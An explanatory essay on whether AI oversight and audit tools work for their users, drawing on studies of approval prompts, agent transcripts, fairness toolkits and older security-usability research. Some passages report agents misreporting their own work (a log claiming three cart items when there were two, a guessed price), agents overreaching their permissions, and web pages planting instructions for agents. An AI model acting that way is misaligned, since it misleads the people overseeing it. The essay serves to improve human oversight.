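# Testing whether AI verification and audit tools work for the people meant to use them

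## The tools, their users and what it means for a tool to work

People use AI verification and audit tools to check AI systems. A programmer might use one to decide whether to let an AI agent (a system that carries out a task through a series of its own actions, such as visiting web pages or running commands) delete a folder. A regulator might use another to decide whether a hiring model treats applicants fairly. The tools range from a yes-or-no box on a screen to a long written report, but nearly all of them rely on a person to make a decision. That person may never open the tool, may misread it, or may look at the fault without noticing it. Testing a tool's usability means finding out how often its intended users make the right decision in the setting where they will use it.

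In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), twelve employees of a large technology company put a question to Magentic-UI, an agent that works through a web browser. They asked how much two adults with children aged five and two would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets if they went four times a year. Magentic-UI displayed its plan, each action, screenshots and summaries as it worked, and then a final answer. The participants had to decide whether that answer was right.

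Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong figure. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them reached the correct figure. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, one because Magentic-UI raised it and the other because they happened to be watching. Another participant saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official site and trusted it anyway. The participants were busy, though. The researchers had them run three tasks at once because people who use agents tend to do other things while they wait.

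### Five decisions and the people who make them

These tools are easiest to sort by the decision each one informs, because that decision determines the intended user and the consequences of a mistake.

| Decision | Tool | Intended user | What a mistake looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow an action | Approval prompt: a request that a person allow or refuse an agent's next action | The developer or other person running the agent | A destructive command runs |
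| Accept an output | Agent transcript: the stored record of an agent's messages, tool calls, results and summaries | Whoever set the task, or a reviewer | A wrong answer goes into use |
| Judge a model | Interpretability tool, which displays or explains a model's internal computations; bias toolkit, which compares a model's results across groups of people | A developer or an auditor | A model with a hidden fault passes |
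| Trust a service | Attestation: a signed statement from hardware about which software it is running | A customer, often through a security engineer | Confidential data goes to the wrong software |
| Act on an audit | Audit report | A regulator, a buyer or an executive | A serious finding changes nothing |

Most of the attestations relevant here come from trusted execution environments, which are isolated parts of a processor that protect the code and data inside them from the machine's operator.

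"Intended user" refers to a role, and one person can hold several roles. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of oversight: real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight, where developers watch for problems across many cases, and compliance oversight, where someone enforces rules and contracts. In their example, a radiologist overrides a bad reading of one scan and also reports the pattern to the people who maintain the system. She needs different information for each task, so a tool that helps her with the first may not help with the second.

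Even users in the same row of the table differ in what they want to know. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, reports that people deciding on an agent's permissions care whether an action matches what they asked for, whether they can undo it, and whether they can work out afterwards what happened. A prompt that shows only the command leaves the reader to figure out most of this.

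The first difficulty for auditors is access. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, distinguish black-box access, where the auditor can only query the system and look at its outputs, from white-box access to its weights and internal computations, and from "outside-the-box" access to code, documents and internal test results. An auditor with black-box access can't use an interpretability tool that needs the weights, however well it works for its developer. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, classified 390 audit tools partly by whether they serve internal auditors, external auditors or both. They also interviewed 35 practitioners, who often adapted existing tools or built their own, so a large supply of tools is weak evidence that the intended users have what they need.

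### What "usable" means

The International Organization for Standardization's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018) gives the standard definition of usability, which is the extent to which specified users can achieve specified goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context of use. Effectiveness is the accuracy and completeness with which users reach their goals. Efficiency is the resources they use, such as time, effort and money, relative to the results. Satisfaction is how far their physical, cognitive and emotional responses to using the system meet their needs and expectations. At the aquarium, effectiveness is whether the participant correctly accepts or rejects the answer, efficiency is how many minutes that takes, and satisfaction is whether he or she is content with the experience.

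ISO treats usability as an outcome of use, and explicitly not as an attribute of the product. The claim "this transcript viewer is usable" therefore has no definite meaning unless it specifies the users, the decision and the conditions of use. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a paper on the summaries that agents write about their own work, cites interviews with seventeen developers who described their oversight as spot-checking and rule-of-thumb judgement, well short of a full review. A test in which participants read every line measures usability under conditions that those developers do not work in.

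For a verification tool, effectiveness has to come first. Efficiency still matters, since people won't keep using a checking tool that takes longer than redoing the task. Satisfaction is harder to interpret, because it can rise while effectiveness stays the same.

The reason is that people respond to what they perceive, and someone who misses a fault feels the same as if there were none. ISO acknowledges in its notes on "use error" that users may be unaware that one has occurred. The last of the three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues comes close to demonstrating this. They built a new display for the agent's transcript, with a checklist of the task's requirements, a list of the agent's assumptions, and links from each item to the evidence. Twelve new participants judged four finished answers with the old display and four with the new one. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, a difference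 of two judgements out of 48. Among participants who wrongly accepted a bad answer, average confidence rose from 3.64 to 4.82 on a seven-point scale. The confidence interval for that increase only just excludes zero, and the sample is tiny. Confidence is also not the same as satisfaction in ISO's sense, though several participants praised the new display for helping them get through so much material. Still, a team that had asked participants only whether they liked the display and felt sure of their judgements would have concluded that it was a clear success.

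*Correlations Among Prototypical Usability Metrics* (2009) cites an earlier meta-analysis in which measures of effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction correlated at only about 0.2 on average, so one measure accounts for about 4% of the variation in another. However, the 2009 paper's own factor analysis supports a single underlying construct of usability with an objective and a subjective side. Satisfaction scores therefore probably carry some information about performance, but they do not carry enough to replace measuring it.

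Expert approval deserves the same caution. Owotogbe and colleagues asked 128 practitioners to rate 43 requirements for auditing frameworks, and 81% of the ratings expressed agreement. They note that nobody has yet evaluated whether the requirements work in real audits.

### Four conditions

For a tool to protect anyone, its user has to open it, understand it, notice the fault and respond correctly. Before AI agents, Cranor described a similar chain for security messages such as phishing warnings in *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*. Users have to turn their attention to the message and keep it there, understand the message, know what to do about it, and remember and apply that knowledge when they need it. She offered this as a checklist for finding where people fail, and warned that the steps need not happen in strict order. Gaube and colleagues give much the same list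 for AI oversight, but add at the start that the relevant information has to be available, and at the end that the overseer needs both the authority to intervene and a feasible way to do so.

The Magentic-UI participants failed at different points on this chain. Several looked mainly at the final result and did not read the transcript. Of the six whose agent had made up a youth price, three did not notice. The one who spotted the unofficial website did nothing about it. A compliance officer who reads an audit report correctly but has no power to suspend the system also fails at the last condition, and redesigning the report will not help.

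The losses at each step multiply. In an invented example, 100 employees each have one faulty answer to check and a tool to check it with. Sixty open the tool, and half of those understand it. Of the remaining 30, 70% make the right decision, a figure that combines noticing and acting, which leaves 21.

$$0.60 \times 0.50 \times 0.70 = 0.21$$

We can multiply the three percentages because each one applies only to the people who got past the previous step. Although none of them looks disastrous on its own, together they mean that only 21% of cases end well, assuming that nobody who skipped or misunderstood the tool reached the right decision by luck or by another route.

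A vendor's laboratory test that trains participants and sits them down in front of the tool meets the first two conditions by design. In the invented example, such a test would correctly report 70%, more than three times the 21% the company would see. Getting 90 people to open the tool instead of 60 would raise the company's result to 31.5% without any change to the display. That is slightly better than the 30% it would reach if everyone who understood the tool decided perfectly.

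### Counting hits and false alarms

"Decides rightly" covers two different abilities, catching faults and leaving sound items alone. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, and the terms here come from that framework, which psychologists use to study how people tell signals from noise. The hit rate is the share of faults users catch, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items they wrongly flag. The base rate is how often faults occur in the material users see in practice. Testers usually work with planted faults, which are known errors added to the material beforehand, because nobody can count the real faults that everyone missed.

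Here are invented counts for a reviewer who checks 1,000 answers from an agent:

| | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer accepts it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty answers | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound answers | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The hit rate is 40 out of 50, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is 95 out of 950, or 10%, and the base rate is 5%. The reviewer is decent, yet fewer than a third of the flags (40 of 135) point to a real fault. The reviewer's overall accuracy is 89.5%, whereas a colleague who accepted everything unread would score 95%. When faults are rare, people can get high overall accuracy without checking anything. With the same hit and false-alarm rates and a base rate of 50%, eight in nine flags would be correct, so the base rate also matters when a team decides whether to release a tool.

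Splitting real results this way changes what they show. Counts worked out from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report show that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with the old display and 13 of 24 with the new one. The two extra correct judgements with the new display came from sound answers that participants had rejected with the old one.

An approval rate, by contrast, cannot be split without more information. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign of habit, and it may well be, but a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were harmless. In a more telling experiment from the same announcement, 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command partway through a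 coding session, and 143 refused it, a hit rate of 13.6%. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic ran this study in support of its own product change, and the announcement's text gives no false-alarm rate for the testers or the classifier, so the hit rates are hard to interpret, since a classifier that blocked every command would have a hit rate of 100%.

A hit rate such as 13.6% applies only to the conditions tested. In an exploratory analysis in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who relied on approval prompts allowed 96 of 238 actions in which an agent overreached, so they caught about 60%. The two experiments used different people, tasks and kinds of fault.

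Some papers define these terms the other way round. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) defines a hit as accepting correct advice from an AI system and a false alarm as accepting incorrect advice. Its false alarms are missed faults in the sense used here, but it counts only cases where the person had at first disagreed with the AI.

All of these rates describe people. A tool has its own accuracy, which can be high when its users do badly or low when they do well. Cranor noted that security analysts traditionally check whether the right indicator appears at the right time and whether an attacker could fake it. An indicator can pass these checks even if nobody looks at it. In Anthropic's experiment, the prompt accurately displayed the dangerous command, and 910 people approved the command.

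The reverse happened to a participant in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, who was ordering a pizza through the agent and added garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items in the cart and the participant believed it, but the cart held two. Training the participant to read the log better would not have fixed the order. The controlled study of the new display had the same problem, because the display put a green tick beside a requirement whenever the agent's own transcript recorded it as complete, whether or not it was. Participants may therefore have accepted some of the 11 wrong answers with the new display because the tick was wrong, rather than through their own mistakes.

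## What studies of encryption, browser warnings and voting showed

An encryption program, a browser warning or a printed ballot can work as designed and still fail to protect people because they don't use it or don't look at it. Computer security researchers have been measuring how often this happens since the late 1990s, long before AI agents existed. Some of their early figures turned out to depend heavily on how they had run the test.

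### Encrypting email

PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) is a program for encrypting and signing email. Each user has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to that user, and a private key, which decrypts it. To send a colleague a secret message, you need their public key and some reason to believe it belongs to them.

Whitten and Tygar (1999), in *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, chose to study PGP 5.0 because its interface was good by the standards of ordinary software. They began with a cognitive walkthrough, in which evaluators step through a program and try to imagine what a novice would think at each point. The walkthrough found problems that a novice might never report. For example, a single button both decrypted a message and verified its signature, but its icon suggested only decryption. PGP also rated each key's "validity" by a rule that users would discover only by reading the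 manual very carefully.

In a laboratory test, twelve experienced email users, none of whom could describe public-key cryptography, played the coordinator of a political campaign. They had 90 minutes to sign and encrypt a secret itinerary and send it to five team members. Four succeeded. Three sent the secret unencrypted, and one of them apparently believed that PGP had encrypted it for him. Seven encrypted the message with their own public keys, so the recipients couldn't read it, and only two of them corrected the mistake in time. Eight participants fetched the team's keys from a public server, where anyone can post a key under any name. Three of the eight worried about whether to trust those keys, and none used PGP's validity ratings.

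The instructions asked for a signed and encrypted message, which favored PGP. Whitten and Tygar point out that when a test prompts people to do a security task, it can't show whether they would have thought of it themselves. PGP also verified the signature whenever a participant decrypted a message, so the researchers could not tell whether anyone had looked at the result. An AI tool's log of completed checks can likewise fail to show whether anyone looked at the results.

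Later researchers repeated the exercise with better software. In 2005, Garfinkel and Miller tested an email system that automatically created keys for each new email identity. Payne and Edwards (2008), in *A Brief Introduction to Usable Security*, report that this was effective against attackers who impersonated someone, but less so against attackers who wrote from a new identity. In 2015, ten pairs of people tried Mailvelope, a PGP tool for webmail, and one pair succeeded. BuzzFeed News reported that only one of the nine pairs that failed had exchanged keys. One participant said that in real life "I would have just given up and called."

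People's trouble with encryption seems to come mainly from handling keys. Private WebMail, which manages keys for its users, has one version that encrypts automatically and another that leaves encryption to the user. In a formal comparison, people did equally well with both on usability, understanding and avoiding mistakes.

### Comparing keys in secure messengers

WhatsApp, Signal and similar apps manage keys for their users, and billions of people now send encrypted messages without thinking about it. But the company's server hands out the public keys, so if the company is dishonest or the server is hacked, Alice could receive an attacker's key in place of Bob's. The attacker could then read each message and pass it on. To rule this out, Alice and Bob can compare a code that their apps derive from the keys, by scanning it in person or reading it out on a call. Researchers call this comparison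 the authentication ceremony.

Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Is that you, Alice?*, asked twelve pairs of friends to send a credit card number through WhatsApp, Viber and Facebook Messenger in turn. They told the pairs to make sure they were really talking to their friend and that nobody else could read the messages, and added that the app should have ways to help. The pairs completed the authentication ceremony in only 5 of 36 attempts (14%). In the other attempts, they recognised a voice, made a video call or asked questions that only the friend could answer. These are sensible ways to check who is at the other end, but they don't reveal whether someone is intercepting the messages.

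The researchers then recruited 24 new pairs and had them read a few slides explaining that a hacker could intercept the traffic and that both friends needed to see the same key. The success rate rose to 79%. That is a large effect for a minute or so of reading, although a study coordinator also prompted pairs who failed with their first app to look for a way to authenticate. Finding and completing the ceremony still took about 11 minutes on average.

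The 79% also includes pairs who compared their keys in ways an attacker could defeat, such as sending the key through the chat whose security was in doubt. The next table separates out these pairs. Its last column gives the average score on the System Usability Scale, a ten-question satisfaction questionnaire scored out of 100.

| App | Counted as successful | Used a method the researchers class as secure | Satisfaction score |
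|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | 19 of 24 pairs | at most 13 | 65.5 |
| Viber | 23 of 24 pairs | 23 | 67.5 |
| Facebook Messenger | 15 of 24 pairs | at most 8 | 67.8 |

Some pairs used more than one method, so the middle figures are upper limits. Together they come to 44 of 72 attempts, or 61%. Viber did best because it shows the key only during a call that the user has to place from within the ceremony, so users cannot choose a worse method. Satisfaction scores did not match success rates. Messenger had the highest score and the lowest success rate, and people who failed with WhatsApp rated it slightly higher than those who succeeded did.

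The researchers later withdrew one of their findings in an *Errata Slip*. They had reported a significant difference between the apps in how long people took to find the ceremony, but the difference was not significant when recalculated. The finding that people completed the ceremony faster in Viber than in WhatsApp still held.

The same group then changed the software instead of the instructions. In *Action Needed! Helping Users Find and Complete the Authentication Ceremony in Signal*, Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues (2018) added a prompt to Signal, simplified the ceremony, and tested the result on 30 pairs of participants who received no training. About 90% of participants found and completed the ceremony in the new version, compared with 30% in the old one, but many remained unsure what the ceremony was for.

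That uncertainty becomes dangerous when an attacker is present. In *Can Johnny be a whistleblower?* (Häring, Grohs and colleagues, 2024), 18 people played a whistleblower in an authoritarian state who must contact three journalists on Signal and send them secret files. The government was impersonating every journalist, so the only safe choice was to send nothing. Seven participants sent the files to at least one impostor. Four of the seven had seen a check fail and asked the "journalist" about it. The impostor replied with the safety number of the current chat, which matched the number on the participant's screen. This reassured them. In terms of the four conditions set out earlier, these participants opened the tool and noticed the fault, but then accepted the attacker's explanation.

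The sample was small, at 18 people, and the study couldn't measure false alarms because every contact was an impostor. One participant said it seemed strange for all three journalists to be unsafe, like an exam in which every question has the same answer. Another took a chance on one of them in the hope of a bonus payment.

People also make mistakes when comparing codes. Cranor's *Real humans, simulated attacks* describes an experiment in which 661 online participants played an accountant who had to compare codes before updating each of 30 employee records. One of the 30 codes was an attack. None of the eight code formats performed very well. Pictures were faster to compare than text, but most participants who compared pictures of unicorns missed the attack. Häring and colleagues report that attacks in that experiment succeeded between 6% and 72% of the time, depending on the format.

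The companies have since begun to automate the check using key transparency. The server keeps a record of which key belongs to which account, and can add to it but not rewrite it. Each app checks that the key it received appears in the record, and outside auditors check that the server has not rewritten the record. Meta (2023) announced this for WhatsApp, then extended it to Messenger with Cloudflare as an auditor (*Key transparency comes to Messenger*, 2025). Signal followed in August 2026, as Yen explains in *Introducing Automatic Key Verification* (2026). Trail of Bits (2026) operates one of Signal's three auditors and wrote that auditor's software from scratch, so a bug in Signal's code is less likely to affect the auditor too.

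Automatic verification still relies on users for some steps. In WhatsApp's version, as of 2025, the user had to start the "automatic" check by hand. If the check suggests a problem, Meta advises users to compare codes manually. Signal's *What is Automatic Key Verification?* gives the same advice for when the automatic check stops being available, for instance because a contact has changed phone number. Because automation removes the routine comparisons, people who have never practised comparing codes must do so when something may be wrong.

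### Browser warnings

When a browser can't confirm a website's identity, it shows a certificate warning. An attacker may be intercepting the connection, but far more often the site's owner has made a mistake, such as letting a certificate expire.

Sunshine and colleagues (2009), in *Crying Wolf*, asked 100 people in a laboratory to look up several facts online, including their own bank balance. The researchers set up the browsers to show a warning at the bank's site, and participants could phone the bank instead. In the Firefox 2 and Internet Explorer 7 groups, 18 of 20 people ignored the warning and logged in. Firefox 3 required several steps to override its warning, and 11 of 20 people completed them. Nine of 20 overrode a warning that the researchers had designed. Results like these helped spread the view that users ignore browser warnings.

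*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) tested that view on more than 25 million warnings shown to real users of Chrome and Firefox. People clicked through about 70% of Chrome's certificate warnings but only a third of Firefox's. In both browsers, they clicked through less than a quarter of the warnings about malware and phishing sites. The general pessimism about browser warnings was therefore wrong, or at least out of date.

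Laboratory and field rates differ for several reasons. People in a laboratory are trying to finish a task for a researcher, often on someone else's computer, and may assume that the university would protect them from theft. The browsers had also changed in the four years between the two studies. In addition, the field figures count warnings rather than people. Firefox by default remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome asked again, so a Chrome user who clicked through to the same misconfigured site every morning was counted every day. A more important limit for verification tools is that a click-through rate, like an approval rate, can't be converted into a hit rate.

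Laboratory researchers can partly solve this by hiding what the study is about. Cranor describes a 2008 study by Egelman, Cranor and Hong in which participants bought paper clips from Amazon, answered questions about shopping and then checked their email for the receipt, where they found a fake message from "Amazon". Nearly all of the 60 participants fell for at least one fake message. When the browser then blocked the page with a warning, 79% of participants heeded it, but only one person heeded a passive warning that did not interrupt the task. Watching people also showed why some failed. One participant took "amazonaccounts.net" for a genuine Amazon address. Others closed the browser at the warning, went back to the email and clicked the same link again, apparently thinking the page was at fault.

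Felt and colleagues (2015), in *Improving SSL Warnings*, tried to write a certificate warning for Chrome that people would understand and obey. They tested wordings in short surveys and then ran a field experiment. Adherence, the share of users who turned back, rose by nearly 30 percentage points. Comprehension improved much less, and the researchers wrote that they had failed to produce a well-understood warning. They credited the gain in adherence to "opinionated design", which makes the safe choice a bright, prominent button and puts the unsafe one behind a link to further details, so a user can follow the cue without knowing what a certificate is.

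Steering people to turn back works well when that is nearly always the right choice or causes little inconvenience, but less well when the right choice depends on the situation. Cranor compares most security dialogs to the warning on a bottle of wine, which matters to some drinkers and not to others, and argues that researchers should test every warning in both dangerous and harmless situations. In one such test, 2,227 online participants saw installation dialogs for suspicious or harmless software. Dialogs that forced people to focus on the key information, for example by making them swipe over it or type it, reduced suspicious installations without reducing harmless ones. The effect of swiping and typing lasted through many exposures, even though people readily tune out familiar warnings. BYU News' *Study of Android users* reports that slight variations in a warning's appearance raised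 adherence by 20%.

### Checking votes

A ballot-marking device lets a voter choose candidates on a screen and then prints a paper ballot, which the voter can read before putting it into a scanner. The paper is meant to protect the election if someone has tampered with the machine, but this works only if voters look at it.

For *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (2020), Bernhard and colleagues set up a realistic polling place with 241 participants and real machines, which they had altered to print one wrong choice on every ballot. Without any intervention, 40% of voters reviewed their ballots, and 6.6% told a poll worker that something was wrong. Of the several remedies the researchers tried, spoken instructions to check the printout helped, and so did a written list of candidates to vote for, which voters could compare with their ballots.

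Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore tested separately whether voters can spot a changed name, using a mock election with 108 participants. Of those who chose to examine the printed ballot, 76% detected the changes. The 6.6% figure is therefore low mostly because voters don't examine the ballot, and a clearer typeface would do little about that.

Internet voting offers evidence from real elections. Since 2013, Estonians who vote online have been able to use a phone to check that the server received their vote as they cast it. About 4% to 5% of them do so. Whether that is enough depends on what the check is meant to protect. Suppose an attacker alters 100 votes at random, and 5% of voters verify. The chance that none of the 100 belongs to a verifier is

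$$0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$$

so the attacker almost certainly leaves at least one voter with evidence of fraud, even though 95 of the 100 victims will on average never know. The calculation assumes that the attacker can't tell who will verify. If verifiers are mostly young and technically minded, for instance, an attacker could target everyone else.

Someone also has to take the complaint seriously. In a hypothetical election with 100,000 voters, changing 500 ballots could overturn a margin of just under 1,000 votes. At the 6.6% reporting rate, 33 of the affected voters would complain, spread across many polling places. An unknown number of other voters would also complain after pressing the wrong name by mistake, so no single poll worker would have much reason to suspect an attack.

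### When ignoring a warning is reasonable

Herley (2009), in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that skipping a check is often a sensible decision, whereas all of these studies treat it as a failure. He pointed out that security experts tend to treat users' time as free. He imagined an attack that hits 1% of users each year and takes each victim ten hours to clean up. Averaged over all users, the harm is a tenth of an hour per year, or about one second a day. Advice that takes each user longer than that to follow wastes more time than the attack does, even if it prevents every case. He added that virtually all certificate warnings appeared to be false alarms, so a user who read each one carefully would spend time for almost no benefit.

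Herley's arithmetic is right and explains a good deal. It fits Akhawe and Felt's finding that people mostly obeyed malware and phishing warnings, which were usually justified, but were readier to click through certificate warnings, which usually weren't. That finding also partly answers Herley, because it shows that users don't reject all warnings. If designers cut the false alarms, it becomes more reasonable for users to heed the warnings that remain.

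The rest of the reply is about who is harmed. Herley averages the loss over all users, but that average is meaningless for some people. Häring and colleagues accept that few users need to compare keys, because an attacker who tampered with keys on a large scale would probably be caught. But they make an exception for dissidents, whistleblowers and government employees, for whom a single interception could be ruinous. In other cases the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision. For example, when a voter skips checking the printout to save a minute, the whole electorate bears the risk.

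For an AI tool, the comparison can be written down. Let $c$ be the cost of checking one item, $b$ the base rate of faults, $h$ the hit rate and $L$ the loss from a fault that gets through. Leaving aside the cost of false alarms, checking pays when

$$c < b \times h \times L$$

Suppose a check takes two minutes, one item in a hundred is faulty, and the reviewer catches half the faults. Checking is then worthwhile only if a missed fault causes a loss worth more than 400 minutes of work. If half the items are faulty, the threshold falls to eight minutes. An employee judged on output gives up the time for the check, while the employer or a customer bears the loss from a missed fault, so the employee may rationally skip a check that the company would want done. Training won't change that, but giving the employee time for checking might.

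### What carries over to AI tools

Checking is a secondary task in all of these studies. People set out to send an email, buy paper clips or vote, and Whitten and Tygar warned designers not to assume that they will go looking for security controls. Checking is also secondary for someone who has asked an agent to book a flight. A test that opens with "please find the errors in this record" therefore skips the step at which most of the voters failed. The jump from 14% to 79% after a few slides suggests how much a test's instructions can change its result.

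An adversary may also be present, which changes what counts as good performance. *Humans in the Loop* (Smith, 2003), an article on security and human-computer interaction, reports a colleague's observation that people who work on security have to plan for the worst that could happen, whereas other computer scientists can mostly plan for what usually happens. A reviewer who catches 90% of ordinary mistakes may catch none that someone has designed to look innocent. With AI agents, the adversary might be the author of a web page who has planted instructions for the agent, or in principle the model itself. The whistleblower study suggests that the evidence for a check should come from outside the thing being checked. Asking an agent whether its own summary is accurate has the same weakness as asking the impostor for his safety number.

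Defaults matter a great deal because many users accept whatever the software offers. PGP reminded people to back up their keys somewhere other than the main hard drive, but then offered its own folder on that drive as the place to save them. Viber's forced call and Chrome's bright button used the same tendency to encourage safer behavior. For an agent, the equivalent design choices include which button the approval prompt highlights and what happens if nobody responds.

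Software should do any check that has a definite answer. Key transparency automates the checking of encryption keys in messengers, and a program can also compare the software named in a hardware attestation with an approved list. People then only have to respond when the automatic check fails. Designers need to test that response separately, because users will face such failures rarely and without practice.

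Much of the work of checking AI systems can't be handed over in this way. When participants compare two keys, anyone who knows the keys can mark the answer right or wrong. Checks of a printed ballot are harder to score because only the voter knows which name should be on it. Whitten and Tygar noted in 1999 that automation might secure a communications channel but could not decide which files a user wants to share. An agent's permissions raise the same difficulty, and its written work is harder still to check. Competent reviewers may disagree about whether a summary is misleading or a hiring model is fair, and without an agreed answer, a hit rate for that kind of fault has no fixed meaning.

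The base rates also differ. Attacks on messenger keys are so rare that researchers writing in 2021 knew of none on a widely used app that had gone through the key server, whereas ten of the twelve completed attempts at the aquarium question ended with a wrong figure. When a tool is wrong that often, Herley's argument favours checking its answers. The case for checking weakens as agents improve, because checks find fewer errors. Users who have stopped checking by then are responding to experience, much as the browser users did.

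## Finding out whether the intended users use the tool

A company can usually find out how many people opened a checking tool last month. That count means little until the company divides it by the number of people who should have opened the tool, which is harder to get.

### Choosing the denominator

In an invented example, a company has 400 developers and a bias toolkit. Sixty developers, or 15%, opened the toolkit last quarter. But the toolkit is meant for the 80 developers who work on models that select or rank people. Forty of the 60 came from that group, so half of the intended users opened it. Those 80 developers also released 200 model versions during the quarter and ran the toolkit on 50 of them, or 25%. This last percentage is the most useful because the company wants to avoid releasing a biased model, and a developer who opens the toolkit may still leave most releases unchecked.

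The denominator of a usage rate should come from a record that people keep for another reason, such as the list of releases. Self-reporting is a weak substitute. According to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), New York City relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. A city spokesman responded to the audit by saying that the latest annual report documented a record number of algorithmic tools. That could mean that agencies use more tools or that they report more of them, and an agency that uses tools without reporting them looks the same as one that uses none.

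Popularity figures don't show what share of a tool's intended users use it. When Ojewale and colleagues surveyed AI audit tools, they collected activity data from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but only 98 of the 390 tools had a repository there. Selenium, a general program for automating web browsers, was among the most popular. Auditors use it to imitate visitors to a site, but most of its users have presumably never done an audit.

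### Logs, interviews and observation

Logs are easy to collect and cover everyone who opens the tool. They can show when people opened it and how far they got. As with PGP's automatic signature checks, though, they can't show whether anyone looked at the result. A script that runs the toolkit every night will show up as heavy use. Logs also miss any use of an audit report that circulates as an email attachment. With approval prompts, the log has to record who switched the prompts off, or those users will be missing from the count.

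Interviews can explain what the logs show, but people misremember routine work and tend to describe what they are supposed to do rather than what they actually do. Who is recruited also affects the answers. Ojewale and colleagues began with people in their professional networks who had done notable audits, some of whom referred them to others. That is a sensible way to find experts, but it can't show how many would-be auditors gave up.

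Watching people do their real work reveals workarounds they wouldn't think to mention. But it is slow, so samples are small, and people are likely to be more careful when a researcher is sitting beside them.

Each method can correct the others if the sampling starts from the denominator. In the invented company, a researcher would use the release records and the logs to find the 150 unchecked releases, ask the developers about a random sample of them, and then sit in on a few upcoming releases. Recruiting from the toolkit's mailing list would be easier, but it would leave out nearly everyone who never used the toolkit.

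### What auditors use and what they lack

Ojewale and colleagues began collecting tools in August 2022 from academic audits, news articles, government reports and legal documents, and found 148. They then searched Google and GitHub for the kinds of tool they had found few of, until they stopped finding new kinds. They had added 181 tools this way by October 2022, and they added another 61 by September 2023. They sorted all 390 by the audit stage at which someone would use them.

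| Stage | What the tools help an auditor do | Count in the paper's text | Count in its summary table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | Find systems and harms worth investigating | 43 | 45 |
| Standards | Decide what to audit against | 184 | 194 |
| Transparency infrastructure | Get controlled access to a company's model or data | 12 | 13 |
| Data collection | Gather evidence without the company's help | 42 | 43 |
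| Performance analysis | Measure and explain a model's behavior | 116 | 126 |
| Audit communication | Explain the results to others | 2 | 2 |
| Advocacy | Press for change afterwards | 13 | 14 |

Each column adds up to more than 390, presumably because some tools belong to two stages. The total also varies by source. A later version of the paper gives 435, and a workshop abstract, *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, gives "over 400". These discrepancies don't change the pattern. There are plenty of tools for setting standards and measuring models, and almost none for telling anyone what an audit found.

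The researchers cite an earlier survey of 152 audit practitioners, in which 62% used existing tools such as IBM's AI Fairness 360 but only 7% followed a standardised framework for the whole audit. Their own interviews with the 35 practitioners from 24 organisations help explain why so many build their own tools. Journalists needed programs to collect data from particular websites, and these programs kept breaking. A government auditor thought existing tools would only complicate the work. An auditor inside a company had a more political reason. If the auditor's team owned the testing infrastructure, nobody could go elsewhere for a second opinion.

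Access to data was among the problems auditors raised most often. One auditor from a civil society group said companies usually give access only to people willing to say nice things. Collecting data without permission carries legal risk, and in 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were auditing its advertising with data donated by users. Auditors who did get data spent much of their time working out what it meant. One said this was 90% of the job, yet the survey found no tool designed for managing or cleaning audit data. Others wanted help choosing among existing tools, or doubted that the popular methods were valid.

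The builders of these tools have rarely checked whether they work for their users. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 226 tools for responsible AI and found that only 82 (36.3%) came with any evidence that their creators had checked usability or effectiveness. Even this figure is generous, because the review counted a hypothetical case study as a check. The review also left out tools meant for governments, so its findings don't cover regulators. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) found that most existing evaluations concern usability, in a narrower sense than ISO's, and not whether a tool changes how people develop AI.

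### Watching developers try fairness toolkits

Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, recruited people whom most studies of tool use miss, those who had run into fairness problems at work but had never used a fairness toolkit (also called a bias toolkit). One such toolkit, AI Fairness 360, offered more than 70 measures of bias at the time and nine procedures for reducing it.

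Each participant first spent 30 to 60 minutes using about 650 student records to build a model that predicted which Portuguese secondary school students needed extra tutoring. In an hour-long interview, participants then explored two fairness toolkits, AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, and chose one to apply to their own model. They thought aloud as they worked, which lets a researcher see where someone gets stuck and what they believe is happening.

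Participants wanted to learn about fairness from the toolkits as well as run their code. They also wanted to get started quickly, fit the toolkits into their existing software, and explain the results to non-technical colleagues. Some misused the toolkits. Deng and colleagues attribute this largely to the lack of time organisations allow for fairness work, so a clearer manual would reduce the misuse only a little.

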